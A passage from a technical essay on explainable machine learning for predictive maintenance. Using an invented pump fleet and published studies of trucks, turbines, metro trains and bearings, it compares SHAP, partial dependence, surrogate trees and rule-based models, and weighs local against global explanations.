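| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Largest absolute SHAP value | 25 | 4 | 15 |
| Partial dependence, high minus normal | 10.3 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Average score with the sign minus average without it | 39.2 | 3.5 | 39.2 |

The last row stays within the observed data, but it attributes the whole 39.2-point difference to vibration and then again to debris. It would attribute the same difference to any harmless reading that happened to occur only in those ten pumps.

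Herbinger and colleagues compared the two kinds of curve for temperature and humidity in a model of bicycle rentals. The curves disagreed most at very low and very high readings. After the researchers divided the data by hour and temperature, the curves nearly matched within each part. Disagreement between the curves on maintenance data is a warning that the model's inputs are correlated and that partial dependence may be based on combinations of inputs that no observed machine has produced.

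### How to recover the rare failure

The simplest remedy is to average over fewer pumps. For pumps that score at least 20%, the alarm level used earlier, the mean absolute SHAP values are 25 for vibration, 15 for debris and 0 for temperature. SHAP's bar-chart function can draw bars for such groups side by side.

However, someone has to choose the 20% cut-off. Lundberg and colleagues avoid this by grouping cases with similar SHAP values. Every SHAP value is in the units of the model's output, so nobody has to decide how to compare degrees of temperature with millimetres per second of vibration. The pump fleet would fall into groups of 790, 200 and 10, with the dangerous pumps making up the group of 10.

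Splitting the fleet by vibration also reveals the effect of debris. Debris raises the partial dependence by 30 points among pumps with high vibration and by zero among the rest. The fleet-wide figure of 0.3 points is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of the fleet (0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 0).

This split is obvious to anyone who can see the formula. For an opaque model, individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves can suggest where to look for such a split. They show how each pump's score changes with one reading, without averaging across pumps. For debris, 990 of the curves are flat and ten rise by 30 points.

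Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, turn this comparison into a procedure. Their software first measures the importance of an input by how much its average curve varies over the data. It then measures heterogeneity, the typical distance between the individual curves and the average curve:

H = √ average of [hₖ(z) − μ(z)]²

Here hₖ is the curve for case k, shifted so that its average is zero, and μ is the mean of those curves. Both measures are in the units of the model's output, in this case percentage points.

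| Input | Importance | Heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.60 | 0 |
| Vibration | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Debris | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Temperature has the same effect on every pump, so its average curve describes each pump accurately. For debris, heterogeneity is ten times as large as importance, so the average curve hides almost the whole effect. But debris's heterogeneity of 0.30 is still small beside 1.60, because it is averaged over a fleet in which only ten pumps matter. An engineer who checked the inputs in order of importance would reach debris last and might stop before then.

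The software next searches for conditions on the other inputs that reduce heterogeneity the most. It keeps a split only if the split increases the share of the model's variance that the curves reproduce:

R² = 1 − average of [f(x) − g(x)]² / variance of f(x)

Here f(x) is the model's output and g(x) is the output obtained by adding up the curves. For a high-risk pump, adding up the three fleet-wide curves gives 12.9% instead of the model's 42%, and over the whole fleet they reproduce only 52% of the variance. Replacing the single debris curve with two, one for each vibration state, allows every score to be reproduced exactly.

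Gkolemis and colleagues use the example of a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. One curve per input reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions, and using separate curves for different regions of the data raised this to 90.2%. Most of the gain came from separating working days, which have two commuting peaks, from days off, which have one broad peak. This score is valuable because few explanation methods include a measure of how much of the model they leave out. However, it doesn't identify the cases behind the unexplained tenth of the variance, and these could include a rare failure with a moderate effect.

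### Surrogate trees

A surrogate is a readable model that imitates the complex one. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, describe the most direct way to build one: collect the complex model's predictions and train a decision tree on those predictions instead of on the real outcomes. At each step, the tree-building algorithm chooses the split that most reduces the variance of the predictions:

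reduction = variance before the split − weighted average variance of the two groups after it

The scores of the 1,000 pumps have a variance of 17.8. Splitting by vibration lowers it to 2.6, while splitting by temperature lowers it only to 15.8. The resulting tree has three rules:

- If vibration is high, the score is 42%.
- If vibration is normal and the pump is hot, the score is 6%.
- Otherwise, the score is 2%.

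This tree puts the rare failure first because squared differences give the ten extreme scores a lot of weight. It matches the model perfectly on all 1,000 pumps without using debris. Since vibration and debris always occur together in this fleet, an equally good tree could use debris and omit vibration. The tree would give a pump with high vibration and clean oil a score of 42%, while the model would give it 12%.

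Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that a surrogate can closely reproduce a model's predictions while using different variables. They compared 12 ways of simplifying random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, on 67 datasets and in 11 simulations. No method was best on every measure. For predicting numbers, trees with a small linear model in each leaf generally imitated the forest's predictions best. In simulations with classes, the most typical tree from the forest matched the forest's use of variables most closely, though such a tree can be deep and may include splits on noise. A surrogate's R² alone therefore doesn't justify using it to decide which sensors a plant can do without.

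Technical settings can also remove the rare failure from the tree. Tree-building software often requires a minimum number of cases in each leaf. With a minimum of 20, no leaf could contain just the ten dangerous pumps. The tree would split only by temperature and give those pumps a score of 2.5%, the average for all pumps that aren't hot.

### Fleet-wide SHAP on Scania trucks

*An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) uses data from 33,641 Scania trucks. Its model, a set of boosted decision trees, uses a truck's latest readings and specifications to assign an undisclosed engine component to one of five classes, from 0 (healthy) to 4 (about to fail).

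A time counter called time_step ranked above every sensor when the researchers averaged SHAP values over trucks and classes. They also drew a beeswarm plot for each class, which shows the direction of each feature's effect, unlike the ranking. In the plot for class 4, low to medium values of time_step strongly raised the predicted probability of imminent failure. Wear normally makes failure more likely over time, so one would expect the opposite. The data preparation may explain this result, because the researchers kept only the last reading from each truck, and a truck whose component fails may leave the records sooner than one that survives.

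The plots for classes 1 to 3 had no dominant pattern, and time_step mattered less in them. On the test trucks, the model got only one of 82 examples of these classes right. Averaging over all five classes therefore mixes two classes that the model uses often with three that it can barely recognise.

An engineer also can't check whether such a ranking makes physical sense, because Scania anonymised the data and the sensors have names like 397_31.

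The plot for class 4 accurately describes what makes the model raise an alarm, but the test results make it weak evidence about what precedes a failure. The model caught 51 of 60 imminent failures, but it also put 2,928 of the 4,903 healthy trucks into class 4. Of all the trucks it put there, 96% were healthy. The task's scoring system encourages such caution because the penalty is 500 points for classing an imminent failure as healthy and only 10 for the reverse mistake.

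### A wind turbine and a group of power plants

*Explainable AI for Industrial Predictive Maintenance in the UNDERPIN Manufacturing Dataspace* (Kapetanas, Weissenfeld and colleagues, 2025) applies Effector to an anomaly detector for a wind turbine. The model forecasts the temperature of a generator bearing from readings taken every ten minutes.

SHAP ranked recent power output first, followed by generator speed and cooling-water temperature. Partial dependence showed the shape of each effect. Speed made little difference below about 1,000 revolutions per minute, but the predicted bearing temperature climbed above that. Cooling-water temperature had a similar threshold at about 30 °C. A maintenance team can do more with these thresholds than with a ranking, provided they hold in practice. Power and speed rise together in a turbine, so some points on the curves probably come from combinations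 that never occur, such as full power at low speed.

The ICE curves lay close together in ordinary operation and spread out at high speed, high power and high water temperature. All the data came from one turbine, and each curve represents a different moment in its operation, so the spread must come from the other readings at that moment. For example, high speed might matter more when the cooling water is warm. Kapetanas and colleagues instead interpret the spread as differences between individual turbines, and recommend monitoring each turbine separately.

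Regional curves could test this by showing the effect of speed separately for cool and warm water. The study discusses the advantages of regional explanations, but its plots are global curves with ICE curves drawn over them. These plots show the operating conditions in which an average is unreliable, but not which other reading is responsible.

*Balancing Performance and Fairness in Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares SHAP summaries for a whole set of distributed power plants with summaries for three clusters of sites. Daily running time consistently ranked first among the inputs, as one would expect if its importance doesn't depend much on location.

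The mean absolute SHAP value of running time ranged from 0.016 for one type of model at one cluster to 12 for another type on the full data. The models' outputs must be on different scales, because a contribution to a probability can't average 12. Readers can compare how such models rank features, but not the sizes of their SHAP values, so running time didn't necessarily matter 750 times as much in the second case.

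### Rules for the fleet and for the alarm

With the methods described so far, an engineer needs one calculation to explain the model's behaviour across the fleet and another to explain a single alarm. A set of rules can do both, because the full set describes the model and the rules that apply to one case explain the prediction for that case.

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events*, Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) built such a system for the compressed-air unit of a metro train in Porto. They wanted to prevent a familiar mistake, in which a workshop replaces the wrong part after an alarm and the train returns a few hours later with the same problem. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings. It reproduces abnormal readings poorly, and an alarm goes off when the reconstruction error exceeds 2.57.

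A second program learns if-then rules that predict this error from the sensor readings. Gama and colleagues intend the whole rule set for engineers and managers, who want to know which components are prone to failure. Workshop staff see only the rules that apply to the current alarm.

Failures were so rare that the first attempt produced four rules, none of which predicted an error above the threshold. The researchers therefore repeated unusual examples during training. The number of repetitions is

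K = |y − ȳ| / σ, rounded up

where y is the reconstruction error, ȳ its mean and σ its standard deviation. If the same method were used on the pump scores, each of the ten dangerous pumps would appear ten times and every other pump once. On the metro data it produced six rules, a third of which predicted errors above the threshold. The usual measure of average error barely changed, so it would not have alerted anyone to the missing failures.

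Gama and colleagues report that the rules correctly identified the cause of all three failures they examined, but the rules did not reproduce the alarms.

| Failure | Autoencoder's error | Error predicted by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Air leak | 3.83 | 1.63 |
| Faulty pneumatic valve | 2.82 | 1.52 |
| Oil leak | 2.74 | 1.61 |

All three predictions are below 2.57, so the rules alone would have classed each of these readings as normal. The valve rule was still helpful because it contained a single condition, on a sensor at that valve. The oil-leak rule is harder to accept because it requires an oil-temperature measure to be below a certain level, although the study associates high oil temperature with a loss of oil. These rules can direct a technician to a sensor, but they only loosely describe what the autoencoder computes.

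### A turbofan model made of rules

*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* avoids this gap between rules and model because its rules make the prediction themselves. Its 13 inputs are sensor averages from the cruise phase of each flight. A single table covering every combination of low, medium and high for these inputs would need 3¹³ (about 1.6 million) rules. Arranging the rules in four levels that follow the engine's structure reduces this to 411.

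1. Ten small rule sets each estimate one health value, such as the efficiency of the high-pressure compressor, from three sensors. Each set has 3³ = 27 rules.
2. The health values determine a damage score between 0 and 1 for each of five components. The worse of a component's two values decides its score.
3. The component scores are combined into one score for each of the engine's two shafts.
4. The two shaft scores determine the RUL.

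"Fuzzy" means that a reading can be partly medium and partly high. Each rule then counts in proportion to how well its conditions fit:

output = w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + … + wₙβₙ

The weights w add up to 1, and β is the value each rule gives. This makes the output change smoothly instead of jumping at a cut-off.

To explain one prediction, an engineer starts at the remaining useful life (RUL) and works backwards to the more damaged shaft, the damaged component and the three sensors behind its health estimate. An ordinary decision tree follows a single path for each prediction, but here up to eight of the 27 rules in a set can apply at once, because each sensor's reading can belong to two neighbouring categories.

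The names along this path are meaningful only because of how the researchers trained the model. They fitted the health estimates to the true values in the simulator, froze them, and then tuned only the 63 upper-level parameters, out of 333 adjustable parameters in the model, to predict RUL. Without this separation, training could have turned the number labelled "compressor efficiency" into whatever best improved the RUL prediction.

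Even so, some labels are more reliable than others. The researchers tried all 286 combinations of three sensors for each health value. No combination measured the condition of the fan or the low-pressure compressor well enough to meet their standards. When they withheld the engines with isolated fan faults from training, the typical error on those engines was 19.6 cycles, compared with 10 to 13 for most other faults, and the predictions were too optimistic. The fan's rules look just as clear as those for the high-pressure compressor, so only tests on data can show the difference in reliability.

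### Can anyone grasp 411 rules?

Nobody can keep 411 rules in mind at once. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a classic estimate that working memory holds about seven items, and a single health estimate in the fuzzy tree already has 27 rules. Grouping rules with the same fixed result reduces the total to 333, which is still too many to keep in mind.

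Lage and colleagues tested how people use much smaller rule sets, such as one with four rules and three definitions. To exclude prior knowledge, they invented rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of aliens. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact would alter it. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did. An earlier version, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), likewise found that extra lines and new concepts slowed people down much more than repetition.

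These results don't transfer directly to the fuzzy tree. Its 17 intermediate quantities between the sensors and the RUL would be hard to keep track of if they were all new, but an engine specialist already knows what a high-pressure compressor is and may therefore find the rules easier to follow. No experiment has tested the tree with such specialists.

*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) counts overlap between rules as another source of complexity. Rules in the fuzzy tree overlap by design, since several usually contribute to one output. An engineer who finds only the best-fitting rule will often have only part of the explanation.

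People can examine the tree one level at a time. They can read the final rules that turn two shaft scores into an RUL, and look at the compressor's 27 rules only when the compressor is in question. The tree's structure also makes it possible for software to prove properties of all 411 rules together, for example that more damage never increases the predicted life, although the researchers didn't do this. Such a proof would be more useful to a safety engineer than reading every rule.

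Curves may be easier to understand than rules, but people still often misread them. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALMs, models that make predictions by adding up the values of one curve per input. An input can have several curves, with a simple condition determining which one applies. In an online study, 25 participants answered questions about how the hour of the day affected predicted bicycle rentals. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% with the heat maps of a model that represents interactions between pairs of inputs. The order of the two displays wasn't balanced, so practice may have influenced the difference. Even with the curves, participants got almost half the answers wrong, although the subject was familiar.

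CALMs also show that a readable model's design can determine how points are divided between inputs. The pump formula becomes a CALM if debris has one curve for high vibration and another for normal vibration. A high-risk pump then gets 10 points from vibration and 30 from debris. If vibration has two curves instead, the predictions are identical, but vibration contributes 40 points and debris none. SHAP assigned 25 points to vibration and 15 to debris. Anyone can read the contribution of debris directly from the model, but its size depends on which of the two equivalent versions training happened to produce.

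### The cost in accuracy

The fuzzy tree's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, is 8.44 cycles on engines with several simultaneous faults and 11.51 cycles across all fault types. Published neural networks for the same family of simulated engines have errors ranging from 6.24 cycles, with about 4 million parameters, to 12.5 cycles, with about 1 million. A network with only 10,631 parameters had an error of 8.20 cycles.

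These figures show only that the fuzzy tree's accuracy is in the same range as the others. The models can't be ranked fairly because the studies used different engines and inputs. The fuzzy tree also had an easier target because its researchers capped the RUL at a maximum value, which lowers the error.

A comparison within the study is more informative. When the researchers replaced the fixed damage scores with ones tuned to predict RUL, the average error on engines with several faults fell from 8.07 to 6.78 cycles. Engine by engine, the difference between the two versions averaged 2.14 cycles, with a 95% interval from 1.13 to 3.34. Both versions were fuzzy trees, so this difference is the accuracy lost by using component scores that keep their meaning, not by using rules instead of a neural network.

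The experiments with CALMs are broader, but none are specific to maintenance. On all 24 datasets, CALMs did at least as well as models with a single curve per input. They matched or exceeded the accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used method based on boosted trees, on six of ten classification tasks but only three of 14 regression tasks. Where XGBoost outperformed the single-curve models, CALMs closed a median of 31% of the gap for classification and 37% for regression. Allowing more conditions per curve raised the regression figure to 49% but roughly doubled the number of interactions a reader has to follow. RUL prediction is a regression task, so the less favourable regression results against XGBoost are more relevant to prognosis.

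A simpler model isn't always easier to interpret correctly. Lundberg and colleagues simulated health outcomes that depended only on age and body mass index, and gradually made the relationship less linear. As they did, a linear model gave weight to irrelevant inputs, which compensated for its poor fit. Boosted trees could fit the curve, so they relied less on those inputs. In a plant, the same effect could give a large weight to a sensor unrelated to the fault, and an engineer reading the short, simple formula would have no reason to doubt it.

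## Why does maintenance research put the single prediction first?

Maintenance researchers generally give local explanations more weight than global ones, according to Ma, Flanigan and Bergés (2023) in *State-of-the-art review and synthesis*. Their review includes understandable outputs among the requirements for running predictive maintenance on digital twins, computer models of physical assets that are kept up to date with sensor data. They argue that maintenance tasks usually concern a fault in one system or component, and that the cases of interest are outliers. Explaining why the model predicts a particular failure in a particular component helps staff diagnose the fault and plan the repair.

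The reviewers claim that local explanations are more useful in maintenance and that the literature discusses them more for this reason. They give reasons for putting local explanations first, but support neither claim with a count of papers or an experiment.

Ma and colleagues report the same emphasis in two industries they chose as opposites. Aircraft of one type are nearly identical, so a system built for one aircraft suits the whole fleet, whereas heating and ventilation systems differ from building to building. Most aviation studies that use model-agnostic methods concentrate on local explanations, although some try to visualise what the whole model has learned. Heating and ventilation studies focus "predominantly" on local explanations, such as LIME, SHAP and gradient-based heat maps.

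Knowing what a model relies on in general is more useful for 300 identical aircraft than for buildings that all differ, so aviation might be expected to emphasize general explanations more than building maintenance does. If both really do put the single prediction first, the cause is probably something they share. It could be the nature of repair work, as Ma and colleagues think, or the explanation software.

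### One work order, one machine

A work order sends a technician to a particular machine. In the invented pump fleet, temperature has the highest average SHAP value, but none of the ten dangerous pumps is hot. A technician inspecting one of them would be worse off with the fleet-wide ranking than with no explanation, because the ranking would draw attention to temperature, the only normal reading.

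But the work order comes at the end of a chain of decisions, and many of the earlier ones concern more than one machine. In an example from Pashami and colleagues, repairing a wind turbine depends on spare parts, transport, available staff and the weather. A planner with five alarms and one crew has to compare turbines, and five separate explanations don't rank the turbines by urgency.

Pashami and colleagues warn of a similar problem at airlines, which could cause long delays by making repairs based solely on even the best predictive models. They also discuss survival analysis, which estimates how long machines of a given kind last and treats each failure as one draw from a probability distribution. They think finding a design's weak points requires looking at the whole population in this way. The argument from work orders is therefore convincing for repair, but much less so for scheduling,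 stocking spares or improving the design.

### Faults are rare

Pashami and colleagues observe that maintenance staff want to know why the model predicts a failure or flags the current operation as abnormal, and rarely need explanations for normal cases. Averages over a fleet mostly describe those normal cases. In the pump fleet, the mean score is 3.2%, close to a healthy pump's 2%, even though ten pumps score 42%.

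The first rules in the Porto metro study missed the failures for this reason. Repeating the unusual examples during training improved the global explanation as well as the local ones, since Gama and colleagues take both from the same set of rules. The rarity of failures is a reason to choose carefully which cases go into a global summary. An engineer can average over alarms only, or give rare cases more weight, and still learn something about the model as a whole.

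The rarity of faults also causes a problem for local explanations. Pashami and colleagues point out that models are seldom trained on a representative sample of faults, and that much of the available fault data comes from idealised conditions. An alarm is therefore often the kind of prediction for which the model has the least evidence. If a pump model gives debris a score of 15 points, a technician would want to know whether the model learned about debris from two failed pumps or two hundred, but the score looks the same in both cases.

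### Finding the right part

Gama and colleagues recount what they call a well-known story in the field, in which a train returned to the workshop after staff had replaced the wrong part. The alarm was correct, so a more accurate alarm would not have helped. Staff made the mistake during fault isolation, when they work out which component is responsible. Pashami and colleagues note that such an error is doubly expensive, because the workshop pays to replace a healthy component and the faulty one still fails. Both papers, which share several authors, conclude that a maintenance system's value depends more on what people do after an alarm than on the alarm's accuracy.

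The story is only an anecdote, and it leaves out why the staff chose that part. They may have replaced the one that usually fails. If 60% of such alarms came from a valve, 30% from the air dryer and 10% from the compressor, a workshop that always replaced the valve would see 40 of every 100 trains return. An explanation that led staff to the right part 80% of the time would cut that to 20. One that was right only half the time would raise it to 50, and staff would do better to rely on the record of past failures. A local explanation is worth following only if it identifies the faulty part more often than that record does, and the story doesn't show whether one would have.

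Staff need several steps to trace an explanation to a part. The compressed-air unit in Porto has 16 sensors, and each is listed in a table under one of four modules: the compressor, the air control panel, the air dryer or the electronic control unit. Each rule that applies to an alarm refers to one or more sensor readings, and staff can look up each sensor's module in the table.

The rule for the faulty pneumatic valve includes only one sensor, H1. Gama and colleagues compared it with a SHAP diagram for the same failure, which showed positive or negative scores for several inputs. They argue that the extra detail may not help in a workshop.

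Even a rule with one condition can lead a technician to the wrong module. The sensor table lists H1 under the air control panel, but the discussion of the failure puts valve H1 in the compressor module. If both are correct, the sensor and the valve it monitors are in different modules, and a technician who relied on the table would open the wrong one.

The rule for an air leak had a different problem: it included a condition on oil temperature. Gama and colleagues attribute this to the constant load on the compressor, which makes the oil reading a side effect of the leak. Explanations like these identify inputs to the model, so someone who knows how the machine fits together still has to work out which part is at fault.

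A prediction can identify which part is likely to fail without explaining why. *Shedding Light on Explainable AI* (2026), a review of research on railways, bridges and other transport infrastructure, uses the example of a rail fastener that a model predicts will fail within days. The review argues that this prediction has limited operational value unless engineers also know what contributed to it, such as abnormal vibration, temperature changes or past wear. A new fastener might solve the problem if the old one was worn out, but it could soon fail too if something is making the track vibrate.

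### Justifying a shutdown

Grounding an aircraft or stopping a reactor is expensive, and the person who orders it has to be able to defend the decision. How strong the reasons need to be depends on the costs. If stopping the machine always prevents the failure, stopping is worthwhile when

chance of failure > cost of stopping / cost of failure

Gama and colleagues report that a breakdown on the line costs a metro operator far more than one unnecessary replacement. In the oil-leak case, the driver received no alarm to return for maintenance, and the motor seized. If a breakdown costs 20 times as much as a replacement, replacing the part is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 5%, so the operator can act on weak evidence. If stopping costs half as much as the failure, it is worthwhile only when the chance is above 50%. An explanation is most valuable when it could move the decision-maker's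 estimate across the threshold.

Someone deciding whether to take an aircraft out of service needs evidence about that aircraft. A general statement that the model relies on sensible readings is not enough, because it is equally true of the aircraft that stay in service.

But the decision-maker also has to know how often such alarms are right, and evidence about one aircraft can't show that. Of the Scania trucks that the model described earlier placed in its class for imminent failure, 96% were healthy. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of any one of those alarms would not have revealed that rate. At a cost ratio of 20, bringing in every truck on the list would have cost more than it saved.

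Pashami and colleagues also mention company lawyers, who may need explanations to assess liability when a failure threatens safety. After an accident, they would presumably ask both why the model gave no warning that day and whether the company had good grounds for relying on it at all.

### Who needs which explanation?

The arguments for local explanations mostly describe the technician's job. Other people who work with the same model have different decisions to make.

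| Role | Decision | What they need to know | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | What to inspect, repair or replace | What is behind this alarm and how serious it is | Local |
| Fleet planner | Which machines to bring in and which spares to stock | How urgent each case is, and which components tend to fail | Both |
| Model developer | Whether to change the data or the model | Why certain predictions are wrong, and what the model relies on | Both |
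| Safety assessor | Whether the model may be used, and within what limits | How the model behaves in all the conditions it may meet | Mainly global |

Gama and colleagues make much the same distinction between workshop staff and managers, and call global explanations "useless" for interpreting a specific failure. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a paper on language models, assigns local explanations to end users because individual decisions affect them. It says that business decision-makers and scientists generally favour global ones. Developers use both. Safety regulators also distinguish between audiences. Since the same division appears outside maintenance, it probably follows from people's roles. Maintenance may differ from other fields mainly in how many of its users are technicians.

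The people who use these explanations need more than the right scope. According to Pashami and colleagues, maintenance engineers may want explanations that relate directly to the technical drawings of their installation, while managers want the costs and savings. A fleet-wide bar chart of sensor scores has the right scope for a planner, but the planner still can't use it to set a budget.

Developers often examine many local explanations together. Pashami and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that relies on one input when it predicts 30 days of remaining life and on a different one when it predicts 29. Each explanation could look reasonable alone, and only a comparison would suggest that the model is unstable. In a real example, a measurement kept rising as a component degraded, but its SHAP score levelled off in three of the four models tested. The researchers considered this illogical,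 and they could see it only by plotting the scores for many predictions.

A safety assessor deciding whether to approve a model before it enters service has no in-service alarms to explain. The assessor can examine individual test cases, but the decision depends on how the model will behave in cases nobody has seen yet. Individual predictions become central later, if something goes wrong.

Pashami and colleagues list four reasons why maintenance staff need explanations: to identify the fault, to foresee its consequences, to plan the repair, and to understand why the fault occurred so they can prevent it in future. They complain that feature importance, by far the most popular approach, addresses none of these needs. That seems too harsh for fault identification, because the reading from H1 did help to identify the valve fault, but it is fairer for the other three. Nobody can tell from scores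 of 25 for vibration and 15 for debris what else the pump might damage, whether it can run until the weekend, or why metal was getting into the oil.

The technician's needs are a good reason to want explanations of single predictions, but they give less reason to be satisfied with the explanations current methods provide. Experiments with maintenance staff are needed to determine whether such explanations improve decisions.

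### What the reviews count

A count of published studies could test the claim that the literature concentrates on local explanations, but the two main reviews of the field don't include one. Mohd Nor and colleagues reviewed 35 papers in 2021 and list the lack of a local–global classification as a limitation of their work. Cummins and colleagues define local and global explanations but sort their 102 papers by method and maintenance task.

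Later reviews have other aims. *Shedding Light on Explainable AI* covers 163 studies and groups their methods as model-specific, model-agnostic, hybrid or human-centred. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) covers 63 articles and concentrates on how systems fit the way maintenance staff work and think. *Exploring Local Explanation of Practical Industrial AI Applications* can't show that local methods are more common than global ones, because one of its search terms was "local explanation techniques".

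The methods that Cummins and colleagues list show roughly why a count would be difficult. They list 18 papers for Shapley values and 12 for LIME, with five under both, so the two methods account for 25 papers. The seven that used LIME without Shapley values produced local explanations, though at least one also used a global method. The 18 that used Shapley values could have reported single predictions, averages or both. Nine more papers used other measures of feature importance. Some of these are global, such as Gini importance, which adds up how much each input improves the splits in a set of decision trees. Almost half of the full sample used interpretable models, which people can read for a single prediction or as a whole.

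Cummins and colleagues say that SHAP is "by far" the most used method in their sample. They think this is probably because it works with any type of model and can provide global explanations. This counts somewhat against the view that maintenance research puts the single prediction first, because it suggests that SHAP is popular partly for its global explanations.

### Needs or convenience?

Local methods may also be common because they are convenient. A researcher can train any model and then add SHAP or LIME with a few lines of code, without redesigning the model or asking a technician what would be useful.

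The change in methods between the reviews fits this account. In 2021, Mohd Nor and colleagues found that the most common approaches were interpretable models, systems based on rules or expert knowledge, and attention, a neural-network mechanism that weights some parts of the input more than others. They expected model-agnostic methods to spread because these work with any opaque model and don't affect its performance. In the 2024 review, SHAP was the most common method. The rarity of faults and the practice of repairing one machine at a time can't explain this change, because neither had changed. However, the reviews' samples differ too much to measure the size of the change, and rules can also explain single predictions.

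Ma and colleagues give a partly technical reason for the methods used in heating and ventilation. They say researchers have turned to model-agnostic methods because the models in this field often can't provide explanations of their own.

The intended audience is further evidence that researchers focus on single predictions for convenience. Cummins and colleagues found that many explanations had no target audience except, implicitly, the model's designer. If so, technicians' needs probably did not determine the scope of those explanations.

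Still, convenience explains SHAP's popularity better than it explains a preference for local explanations. The same software can draw a bar chart for the whole fleet, and Gini importance, a global measure, is at least as easy to obtain. The maintenance task also matters. Mohd Nor and colleagues found that most studies of diagnosis and anomaly detection used explanation methods to carry out the task as well as to explain the result. Finding which readings set off an alarm is part of diagnosing the fault, and it involves explaining a single prediction, whatever software is available.

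Both causes are probably at work, and the published reviews can't separate them. Pashami and colleagues say that neither researchers nor practitioners agree on which explanations are relevant to predictive maintenance. To help separate the causes, a future review could record whether each explanation is local or global and who it is intended for. If practical needs are the main cause, local explanations should be more common for technicians than for developers. But many existing papers name no intended user, so a reviewer would have to leave them out of the comparison.

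## Which model errors go unseen when only alarms are explained?

Many explanation systems run only after an alarm. Gama and colleagues' system for the Porto metro shows staff the matching rules only if the reconstruction error exceeds the threshold. The what-if analysis proposed by Cummins and colleagues also begins with a detected anomaly. Neither explains a fault that the model misses. When an alarm is right for the wrong reason, its explanation can also look sensible.

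### Faults that raise no alarm

Suppose a pump has metal debris in its oil but normal vibration. The invented model, score = 2 + 10V + 4T + 30VD, gives it a score of 2%, the same as a healthy pump and far below the 20% alarm level. The debris can be an early sign of wear, so an engineer might well want to inspect this pump.

A local explanation wouldn't necessarily help. With a healthy pump as the baseline, the Shapley values are zero for all three inputs, just as they would be for a healthy pump. LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood does better because it gives vibration a slope of 40, which shows that the pump is one reading away from a score of 42%. But nobody is likely to run LIME on a pump that scores 2%.

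A two-way effect table shows the problem without anyone having to pick out the pump first. These are the scores at normal temperature:

| | Clean oil | Debris in oil |
|---|---|---|
| Normal vibration | 2% | 2% |
| High vibration | 12% | 42% |

The first row shows that debris alone changes nothing. None of the 1,000 pumps in the fleet has debris without vibration, so only a method that tries unobserved combinations can expose the gap. The engineer still has to know that debris matters and look at the right pair of inputs, which is one of 91 in a model with 14 sensors.

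*On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* (2021) presents PROTEUS, a method that looks for a small set of inputs that is enough to determine whether a detector would flag any given case, including new ones. An engineer could check whether the set is missing any sensors that should be in it. Because the inputs are chosen to reproduce the detector's decisions, including its mistakes, the set can't identify a missed fault by itself.

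Operators can catch more faults by lowering the alarm threshold, but they also get more false alarms. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, measured this trade-off on bearings absent from the training data. When they set the threshold to catch 90% of outer-ring faults, the best model for each dataset also flagged 8% of the signals without such a fault in the University of Ottawa data, 42% in the Case Western Reserve University data and 60% in the Paderborn University data. The other 10% of outer-ring faults raised no alarm, so they would get no explanation if only alarms were explained.

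Local methods can explain missed faults once somebody knows about them. In the Paderborn experiment described earlier, the attributions for a fault that one network missed were spread over irrelevant frequencies. Tang and colleagues point out that false negatives are hard to trace to their cause in a model that nobody can explain. A workshop could routinely explain the last few predictions before every breakdown. For the Scania trucks, this would have covered the nine out of 60 imminent failures that the model missed, but only after each breakdown had happened.

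### Models that recognise the bearing instead of the fault

A shortcut is an unintended cue in the training data that lets a model get the right answer without using the relevant features. Researchers often call the result a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the examiner's body language (*Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, 2019). Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

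The best-documented shortcut in fault diagnosis involves the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) bearing data, the field's most widely used benchmark. Engineers cut small faults into bearings with electrical discharges and ran each faulty bearing in a motor at four loads. *Advancing machine fault diagnosis* (2025) cautions that the recordings were not made specifically for machine learning.

Many studies train a model on data from some loads and test it on data from another. Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022), in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, pointed out that the same physical bearings then appear in both sets. Every bearing has small peculiarities, so a network can learn to recognise a particular bearing and associate it with an outer-ring fault, which doesn't help it diagnose a bearing that wasn't in the training data. This is a form of data leakage,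 in which a flaw in how researchers collect or divide the data creates a link between inputs and answers that won't exist in service.

*Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) reports accuracy figures from two studies. The networks that Hendriks and colleagues tested reached 95% when the researchers divided the data by load, but 53% when they divided it by fault size, which puts different faulty bearings in the training and test sets. In *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* (2023), a simple statistical classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.5% when the test used faulty bearings that were not in the training data. Even the lower figures may be too high, because both studies trained and tested on recordings of the same pair of healthy bearings, the only pair in CWRU.

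In these comparisons, dividing the data differently also changes the training set, so a model might do worse simply because it trained on fewer bearings. Vieira and colleagues ruled this out by keeping each trained network fixed and changing only the test recordings. The table gives their results for networks that received frequency spectra, measured by the area under the ROC curve, averaged over fault types. For each fault type, this area is the probability that the network scores a random signal with the fault above a random signal without it, so guessing gives 50%.

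| Dataset | Unseen bearings | Training bearings in another condition | Unused parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 64% | 100% | 100% |
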